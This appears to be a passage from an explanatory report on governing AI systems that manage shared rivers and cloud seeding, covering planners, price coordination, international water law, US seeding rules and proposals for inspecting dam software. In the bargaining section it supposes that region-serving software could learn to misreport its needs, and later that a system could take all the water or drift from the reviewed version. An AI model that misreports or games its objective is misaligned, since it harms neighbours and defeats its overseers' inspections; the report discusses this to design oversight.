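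The signal increased the agents' total earnings by an average of 258 per cent across the settings tested. That average includes some very large gains where fish were scarce and the agents would otherwise have wiped them out, and gains of less than 10 per cent where fish were plentiful. With a different learning algorithm, the agents never learned to sustain the stock, with or without the signal.

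A shared calendar could help irrigation districts along one canal avoid all drawing water on the same day. It would not by itself restrain a district that loses nothing by taking water on another district's days.

Another approach is to train a planner to share out the resource. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested one on groups of four people playing a game with a shared pool of up to 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the planner gave units to the players, who decided how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent before going back into the pool.

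The researchers compared the learned planner with three fixed rules, using 40 groups for each. When everyone received an equal share, players could keep their units and rely on others to refill the pool. All four were still active at the end in only 5 per cent of groups. When shares were proportional to what players had returned in the previous round, anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. No group under this rule kept all four players, though at least one lasted in 60 per cent of groups. A mixture of the two rules kept everyone in 30 per cent of groups.

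Under the learned planner, at least one player lasted to the end in 65 per cent of groups, and in 55 per cent of those groups all four were still active. Total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule and were more equal across players. The researchers had trained the planner on simulated players that imitated people from earlier games. It usually cut off players who returned nothing, but only for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller.

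An earlier version of the paper, by Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, describes how they turned this behaviour into a rule that people could understand:

player's share = w × equal share + (1 − w) × share proportional to what the player last returned

w = (units in the pool ÷ 200)²²

The large exponent keeps the rule close to proportional until the pool is nearly full. At 180 units, w is only about 0.1. Players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the first learned planner, with less inequality. Players earned somewhat more under a later, retrained planner, but they considered the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. This is a good argument for using machine learning to find a rule and then letting people apply a plain version of it.

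Both the planner and the rule require control of the whole pool. A joint authority that owned a reservoir could use something similar, but A gets its water from the river, so it doesn't need a planner to give it any.

### Exchanging forecasts

Regions that can't agree how to divide the water may still agree to share their plans. Suppose B's farmers must plant before they know whether A will leave them 20 units of water or 60, and the two are equally likely. Planting enough to use one unit costs 4, and the crop is worth 12 if it gets water. Without a forecast, their best choice is to plant for 60, which earns 480 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, an average of 240. With an accurate forecast, they would plant for 20 in bad years and earn 160, raising the average to 320. A's forecast is therefore worth 80 a season to B, even though A releases no more water.

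*Assessing the value of cooperation and information exchange* (Giuliani and Castelletti, 2013) is a study of the Zambezi, which eight African countries share. Separate authorities run the river's four largest reservoirs, mainly for hydropower. The dams have changed the flow into the river's delta in Mozambique. According to Giuliani's thesis, which includes the study, the average flow there from February to April was 64 per cent lower after the Cahora Bassa dam was completed than before.

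Each simulated authority used *model predictive control*. It forecast the water coming in, planned its releases for the period ahead, carried out the start of the plan, then replanned with newer data. Giuliani and Castelletti compared three arrangements. In the first, the authorities acted independently. In the second, they shared all their information but still served only their own interests. In the third, a single plan served the whole system. The improvement from the first to the second is the value of information, and any improvement from the second to the third is the value of full cooperation.

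Sharing information helped the downstream authorities adapt better to what those upstream did, and it particularly helped the environment. On parts of this river a warning can arrive long before the water, which takes about two months to cross the wetlands between two of the dams. Sharing is also easier to agree on than joint operation, since nobody has to accept a worse plan. But Giuliani notes that upstream countries tend to withhold information because it gives them an advantage, and a simulation in which everyone shares everything truthfully can't show whether they would stop withholding it.

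### Adjusting a price until the plans fit

Controllers can go further and revise their plans together before anyone opens a gate. A coordinator announces a price for water, and each region's software replies with the amount it would use at that price. If the replies add up to more than the river carries, the coordinator raises the price. If they add up to less, it lowers it. Using the benefit formulas from the first section, A would ask for 100 − 10 × price and B for 120 − 10 × price. Suppose the price starts at 4 and rises by 0.04 for each unit by which the requests exceed 100:

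| Round | Price | A's plan | B's plan | Total requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 140.0 |
| 2 | 5.60 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 108.0 |
| 3 | 5.92 | 40.8 | 60.8 | 101.6 |

The plans soon approach 40 and 60, and the price approaches the 6 derived in the previous section. Each region has to reveal only its planned use, not its benefit formula. Like the gradual tax in that section, the price has to move in small steps, or it will swing back and forth without settling.

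The procedure determines how to divide the water but not who pays for it. If A is entitled to the river, A sells 60 units to B for 360. If B is entitled to it, B sells 40 units to A for 240. Unless they agree on who is entitled to the river, A has no reason to take part.

A large network of reservoirs may need a method with no coordinator. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence*, each simulated reservoir follows three rules modelled on flocks of starlings. A reservoir loses reward if its releases differ too much from its neighbours' average, if they are too similar to any one neighbour's, or if the neighbourhood misses a target flow for the river's ecology. After training, the system scored 8.8 per cent higher than centralised approaches and used 27 per cent less computing.

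These are early results from an artificial grid. One experiment produced many more distinct release strategies among the reservoirs than a simpler method did, but variety alone doesn't prevent floods. The penalties for ignoring neighbours helped agents that already shared a goal, but a government that wanted to keep its water could set those penalties to zero.

### Bluffs and broken promises

The price procedure works only if the regions report honestly. Suppose A is entitled to the river. A can raise the price by asking for 20 units more than it wants at every price, and B can lower it by asking for 20 fewer. These are the final benefits after B has paid A:

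| | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 680 | 180 | 860 |
| Only A exaggerates | 725 | 125 | 850 |
| Only B understates | 625 | 225 | 850 |
| Both misreport | 660 | 160 | 820 |

Each region does better by misreporting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both do it. The bargain meant to solve one social dilemma therefore creates another. Software trained to maximise its region's benefit could learn to misreport without anyone telling it to.

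Hidden information can prevent a deal. Suppose 60 units of water are worth either 300 or 540 to B, and A knows only that the two values are equally likely. Supplying the water costs A 180. If A asks for 300, B always accepts and A gains 120. If A asks for 540, B accepts half the time and A gains 360 from each sale, so its average gain is 180. A therefore asks for 540, and half the time the water stays with A even though both regions would have gained from a sale.

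Even an honest agreement can fail if nothing binds the regions to it. If B pays 360 in spring for water due in summer, A can take the money and keep the water, which leaves it with 860 instead of 680. B would presumably never pay again, and A would lose 180 in every later season. A therefore gains by cheating if it values next season less than half as much as this one. If B had paid only 200, A would have less to lose by cheating, and would keep the agreement only if it valued next season at least 90 per cent as much as this one.

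Paying as the water arrives reduces the temptation. If B pays 6 for each unit, neither region has much money or water at risk at any time, and both gain from almost every exchange. But B's farmers have to plant for the whole season. Once they have received half of their 60 units, A could stop the flow and demand a higher price. If the crop would die without the rest, the last 30 units would be worth up to 540 to B, three times the agreed 180.

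## Law, monitoring and enforcement across borders

An agreement that A can break halfway through the season is worth little to B unless somebody can make A keep it. Courts and police can do that within one country, but between countries B has to rely on treaties, *customary international law* (unwritten rules that governments treat as binding) and whatever pressure it can apply itself. Governments have developed these rules much further for rivers than for the weather. In nearly all of them, governments assumed that people would make the decisions, and would make them slowly enough for the two sides to exchange letters first.

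### What each river doctrine would tell the software to do

Absolute territorial sovereignty, the principle that favours upstream countries, is also called the *Harmon doctrine* after Judson Harmon, the US attorney general who advised in 1895 that international law did not oblige the United States to leave water in the Rio Grande for Mexico. The opposite doctrine, absolute territorial integrity, protects the whole flow for downstream countries.

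Most lawyers consider both doctrines dead, but Meshel argues in *The Harmon Doctrine is Dead, Long Live the Harmon Doctrine!* that governments still make similar claims in court. One example is Mississippi's claim to own groundwater that Tennessee's wells were drawing across the border, which the US Supreme Court rejected in 2021.

The prevailing doctrine is a compromise in which each country may use an equitable and reasonable share of a shared river, but must take all appropriate measures to avoid causing significant harm to the others. The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), in force since 2014, contains both rules. Egypt, Ethiopia, India and Pakistan abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted it. But the two rules are also customary law, so they bind countries that never joined the convention.

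The convention sets no figure for "significant". The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted it, describes significant harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The table tries limits of 5 and 10 per cent of the 700 that B would gain from having the whole river:

| Doctrine | What A's software would do | Units A takes |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute territorial sovereignty | Maximise A's benefit | 100 |
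| Absolute territorial integrity | Leave the flow unchanged | 0 |
| No significant harm, with a 5% limit | Maximise A's benefit within the limit | 13 |
| No significant harm, with a 10% limit | Maximise A's benefit within the limit | 22 |
| Equitable and reasonable use | Depends on the weights somebody chooses | Perhaps 40 to 60 |

At the joint optimum of 40 units, B loses 160, or 23 per cent. A strict ban on significant harm would probably rule that out, but the convention is not that strict. A country that causes significant harm despite taking care must consult the other country about reducing it and, where appropriate, discuss compensation. A could therefore lawfully take 40 units if that was its equitable share, though it might owe B compensation.

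Equitable use is hard for an engineer to turn into an objective because the convention gives no weights to the factors it lists. These include climate, the people who depend on the river, existing uses and the alternatives to them. A lawyer could defend any of the five aims compared earlier, which produce the range in the table.

A country's fair share of shared water can also change. In *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022), a case between Chile and Bolivia, the International Court of Justice held that countries must not apply the principle of equitable and reasonable use in an abstract or static way, but must compare their situations and uses at a given time. A limit that was fair when an engineer programmed it could therefore become unfair after a drought or a large movement of people.

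### Notice, assessment and a pulp mill

Countries must also warn each other about projects that could do serious damage. The best-known case is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). The River Uruguay forms part of the border between the two countries, and a 1975 treaty created a joint commission to help manage it.

Under the treaty, a country planning a project must inform the commission before issuing the first environmental permit. The commission has 30 days to decide whether the project might cause significant damage to the other country. If it might, or if the commission can't decide, the planning country must send its neighbour the technical details and an environmental impact assessment. The two countries then negotiate, and construction has to wait. If they haven't agreed after 180 days, either can go to the court.

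Uruguay issued permits for two mills, in October 2003 and February 2005, without first informing the commission. It also authorised construction while the countries were supposed to be negotiating. Argentina sued in May 2006, and one of the mills started operating in November 2007. In April 2010, the court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken the rules on notice and negotiation, but by eleven votes to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river.

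The International Court of Justice refused to order the mill's removal or award compensation, saying that its declaration of wrongdoing was enough. The treaty's ban on construction had ended when the talks failed. Argentina also had to prove its pollution claims, because the court held that a precautionary approach does not shift the burden of proof to the country running the project.

A government can therefore fail to give notice, lose the case and still keep the mill. But the judgment did strengthen the duty to assess a project's effects before building it. McIntyre, in *The World Court’s Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, stresses the court's finding that customary law requires an impact assessment when a project could do significant harm across a border. This duty also applies to countries without a treaty like the one on the River Uruguay.

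In the Silala case, the International Court of Justice held that a country must notify its neighbour of a planned measure only where there is a risk of significant harm. It rejected Chile's argument that a country must share information about any planned measure that might affect the river, for better or worse. Bolivia's projects near the Silala included a small military post and ten small houses that nobody had lived in, and Chile had not shown that the projects posed any risk.

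The country planning the project makes the first assessment of that risk. If A used a model that covered only its own territory, it would find no risk to B and conclude that it had nothing to report. A court could reject that assessment as inadequate, but B would first have to find out about the project in some other way.

### The thin law of weather

The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) took effect in 1978 and has 78 members. It bans military or other hostile use of techniques that change the environment, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. No comparable treaty covers ordinary cloud seeding.

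ENMOD's ban on hostile use does not cover peaceful cloud seeding, even if the seeding dries out a neighbour. If an AI system gives the neighbour's rain a weight of zero, it ignores that rain, which does not by itself make its use hostile. A negative weight, which means the system scores better when the neighbour loses rain, would be much stronger evidence of hostile use, but ENMOD would still apply only if the effects were large enough.

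The UN Environment Programme issued non-binding guidance for peaceful weather modification in 1980. It recommends that countries assess effects beyond their borders, share the results, and notify and consult their neighbours. The World Meteorological Organization kept a voluntary register of national projects until 2007. The general duty to prevent significant harm applies to the air as well as to rivers. But a country that sued over lost rain would have to prove that seeding caused the loss, and a seeding trial could take decades or longer to show that.

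China has more detailed rules for disputes within its own borders. Regulations from 2002 require provinces to consult each other before seeding across a provincial boundary. If they can't agree, the national weather service decides. These rules did not prevent the accusations in Henan two years later, which were between cities in the same province. The government has since divided the country into six weather modification regions, with a national centre to coordinate operations between them.

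These rules do not require Chinese officials to consult other countries. In an impact assessment for the northwestern region, officials predicted about 1 per cent more precipitation outside the target areas. They expected most of it to fall in China because weather there generally moves from west to east, and they did not consult any neighbouring country. Chinese law requires operators to pay for losses they cause by breaking the rules, but it has no compensation scheme for losses from lawful seeding.

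### Texas ranchers and the bans that followed

American courts have considered who is entitled to rain. In the 1950s, farmers around Fort Stockton in West Texas hired a company to prevent hail by seeding clouds. Ranchers in the nearby Davis Mountains said the company's aircraft were destroying their rain, and several testified that promising clouds had broken up ten to twenty minutes after a plane arrived. The experts disagreed about whether seeding could do this.

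In *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Rounsaville* (1958), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas sided with ranchers who had sued to stop cloud seeding. It held that a landowner is "entitled to such precipitation as Nature deigns to bestow" from clouds over the owner's land. But it narrowed the trial judge's order to cover only seeding above the ranches of eight plaintiffs, and expressly left open whether a landowner could stop seeding anywhere else. The ruling would not have helped someone who lost rain because a plane seeded clouds 50 km upwind.

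The ranchers' evidence was also weaker than it sounds. Clouds can disappear on their own, as the one over Toyama Bay did, and the ranchers had no record of similar untreated clouds for comparison.

In *Southwest Weather Research, Inc. v. Jones* (1959), the Texas Supreme Court kept the restrictions in place until a full trial could settle the scientific and legal questions. It did not decide whether anyone has a right to natural rain. In 1950, by contrast, a New York court had refused to stop New York City's rainmaking during a water shortage, saying that the resort owners who sued had no property rights in the clouds.

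Some states have gone much further than the Texas courts. The University of Houston Law Center (2026) counted 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 to prohibit weather modification, solar geoengineering or both. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. According to E&E News' *Iowa considers criminalizing cloud seeding, geoengineering*, only Florida made violations a crime. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida cracks down on ‘cloud seeding’ under new weather modification ban* reports that the state's public airports must also tell officials about any aircraft with weather modification equipment.

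Most of these bills fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* counted 70 in a single legislative session, and one became law.

A state's ban does little about seeding in neighbouring states. Tennessee's law, as quoted by State Affairs, covers releases "within the borders of this state", so it would not apply if operators in a neighbouring state seeded clouds that later passed over Tennessee. The University of Houston Law Center instead recommends permits, which would let a state set conditions and track who is doing what. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) makes a similar case and praises Alaska for moving away from a ban. Both organisations are advocating for permits, which would protect neighbours only if their conditions covered effects across the state line.

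### From declaration to penalty

Enforcing any rule takes five steps. The operator declares what it plans to do, somebody observes what it does, experts work out whether that caused the harm, a court or commission decides the case, and somebody imposes a penalty.

American cloud seeding often goes wrong at the start. Federal law requires operators to send a report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least 10 days before they begin, and another no more than 45 days after they finish. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) examined a representative sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's public database, and estimated how often the reports had problems:

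| Problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Initial report with at least one error | 78% |
| Initial report without the required map | 32% |
| Initial report with an incomplete map | 36% |
| Interim or final report with at least one error | 21% |

Only about a third of initial reports had a complete map of where the seeding would take place, which is what a neighbour would need most. The reporting form doesn't specify units for the amount of seeding material, so one operator could report grams and another pounds. In four of the ten states with weather modification programmes, state websites described activities that had no report in the database.

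NOAA officials told GAO that they don't actively look for missing reports. They accepted GAO's recommendations, which include written guidance for checking reports and clearer instructions for operators. They also pointed out that NOAA oversees the reporting but has no authority over cloud seeding itself.

Rivers are easier to monitor than cloud seeding, because B can put its own gauge at the border and satellites can measure the surface of A's reservoir. Seeding from aircraft sometimes leaves lines on radar, but a seeding generator on a hillside is easy to miss. Even with good observations, experts may be unable to show who caused the harm, particularly when it involves rain.

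B also needs a court or other body that can hear its complaint. American states can sue one another in the Supreme Court, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its authority. Argentina could sue because the 1975 treaty allowed it. If both countries have joined the UN watercourses convention and six months of negotiations fail, either can demand a fact-finding commission. The commission may enter both countries and inspect equipment, but it can only make recommendations.

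The less reliable each step is, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose A has promised, without payment, to take 40 units, but would gain 180 by taking 100 instead. If each of the five steps succeeds four times out of five, all five succeed only about a third of the time. The penalty would then have to be at least 549 to make cheating unprofitable, slightly more than the 540 that B would lose.

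For seeding, the chance of proving harm might be much lower, since the ten-year trial described earlier had only about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent loss of rain. If the third step had the same chance of success, only one violation in 41 would lead to a penalty, so the penalty would have to be 41 times the operator's gain to offset it. The highest federal fine for deliberately failing to report seeding is $10,000, and NOAA has never imposed one. State and local agencies in nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on seeding in 2024.

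These figures suggest putting more effort into the early steps than into heavier penalties. If better reports, gauges and expert methods raised the success rate of each step from 80 to 95 per cent, the penalty needed on the river would fall from 549 to 233.

### Rules that lasted

Ostrom's long-lasting communities relied more on close monitoring than on heavy penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that such institutions tended to share:

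- It is clear who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most users can help to change the rules.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government lets them organise themselves.
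- In large systems, local groups operate within larger ones.

A river commission can meet several of these conditions, since a river has a visible course and both countries can appoint monitors. Cloud seeding does not meet the first, because nobody can say which clouds belong to whom or how far downwind the group of users extends. American penalties for breaking seeding rules also range from almost nothing under federal law to possible felony charges in Florida, with few of the gradual increases used by the communities Ostrom studied.

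The people in Ostrom's communities expected to deal with one another for years, but governments sharing a river usually have no shared authority above them, and the officials who negotiate an agreement may be gone by the next drought. Ostrom's conditions are still a reasonable checklist for a treaty, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the treaty will last.

Her work on irrigation shows how monitoring can take almost no extra effort. Where farmers took water in turn, the next farmer in line had to be at the canal anyway and would notice if the previous farmer took too long. Checking a gauge at the border could likewise take B almost no extra effort, if B's operators already needed the reading to run their own dams.

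Janssen and colleagues compare the upstream villagers in their irrigation games to "stationary bandits", robbers who stay in one place and so would lose future income if they ruined their victims. The upstream villagers likewise needed the downstream players to keep contributing.

A simplified version of the game shows why the first player can earn more by leaving water for the others. Five players each put 10 tokens into the canal. Each token brings two units of water, so the canal carries 100 units, and each unit is worth one token. If the first player takes 60 units and leaves 10 for each of the others, the others recover their contributions and the first player gains 50 tokens a round after subtracting its own. If the first player takes all 100 units, it gains 90 tokens in that round, but the others then stop contributing, and its own 10 tokens bring in only enough water to gain 10 a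 round. The two strategies earn the same total over two rounds, but over three rounds sharing earns 150 tokens and taking everything earns 110.

Software in the first player's position would discover this only if it planned at least three rounds ahead and its simulation included the others' decision to stop paying. If the simulation treated their payments as fixed, the software would learn to take everything. Real players may also rebel before they reach the break-even point.

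### When software opens the gate

Software could make some of this enforcement easier. An official who favours A's farmers can deny it, but engineers usually have to write down the system's objective, which a neighbour could ask to read. The system can also log every reading it receives, every release it chooses and every time a person overrules it. The arrangements below for using such records are proposals, not existing law.

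A trained system may not do what its objective suggests, so B's inspectors could run A's software on simulated rivers as well as read the objective. Suppose one version has a fixed cap of 40 units and another gives B's benefit full weight. Both take 40 units in a normal year, so B could watch the real river for years without learning which one A uses. In a simulated drought with 60 units in the river, the capped version still takes 40 and the other takes 20.

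A could replace the software after the inspection. To detect this, the inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the software running at the dam. This would not stop A from feeding the software false readings or overruling it by hand, so B would still need its gauge. A might also reasonably refuse to hand over software that could help an attacker take control of a dam, in which case the two countries could let a joint commission run the tests.

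Treaty procedures are much too slow for an AI system's individual decisions. Under the UN convention, a country that receives notice of a project normally has six months to reply, and the project has to wait. A system like Ningbo's, which revises its advice every five minutes, would make more than 50,000 revisions in that time. Even during the 10-day notice period for American cloud seeding, it would make 2,880.

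A country could instead notify its neighbour of the whole system, including its objective, its limits and the range of releases it may choose without approval. Installing the system would count as a planned project, as would changing its objective or retraining it. If the software kept learning while it ran the dam, its behaviour could gradually drift from what the neighbour had reviewed, so the agreement would need to require regular new tests. A limit on how quickly the flow may change would also give people downstream time to react, whatever releases the software chose.

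Under international law, a government is responsible for what its own water authority does, whether an official or a program decides how much water to release. If the operator is private, the government has to show that it took proper care to prevent significant harm. In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice held that information from the mill companies could not replace the notice that Uruguay owed. A software company's safety report presumably couldn't replace a government's notice either.

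The duty to prevent harm, however, covers a government's conduct and doesn't require it to guarantee the result. If A tested its software for effects downstream and kept trained staff at the controls, it might have broken no rule even if it still caused a shortage. B would have a much better case if A had never run such a test.

A farmer in B might prefer to sue the operator or the software supplier. European law already allows some cross-border claims of this kind. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that Dutch market gardeners could sue a French mine over salt in the Rhine, either where the mine released the salt or where the salt did the damage.

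Suing the supplier would be harder. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But they don't cover damage to property used only for work, which would exclude most of a commercial farmer's crops. The European Commission proposed a separate law on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's AI Act classes some water software as high-risk, namely AI systems intended as safety components in running the water supply. A program that prevents dangerous pressure in the pipes would probably qualify. A program that decides how much water to keep for A's farmers might not, unless its failure could endanger people or property. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the company that supplies them to assess foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. (The Commission proposed in November 2025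 to postpone these duties, which originally had a deadline of August 2026.)

That requirement is not limited to risks to people living in the EU, so a supplier should consider the risk that someone across the border might drown. An ordinary loss of irrigation water is harder to bring under the requirement, because it may reduce a farmer's income without endangering anyone's health or safety. The Act also requires many public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but it exempts systems for critical infrastructure, including water supply.

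The Act's rules on reporting accidents leave another gap. Serious damage to property or the environment counts as a serious incident, and the supplier has to report it to the authorities of the EU country where it happened. If a dam in the EU caused damage in a country outside it, there would be no such authority to tell. If the dam were outside the EU and the farmers inside, the Act probably wouldn't apply, because it covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and the operator would be using the software's advice at the dam.

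The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which operators must store for at least six months. EU authorities can demand to see them, but a neighbouring government has no such right. Argentina waited almost four years for its judgment in the Pulp Mills case, so in a similar dispute over a dam, the operator could lawfully have deleted the logs long before the judges ruled.
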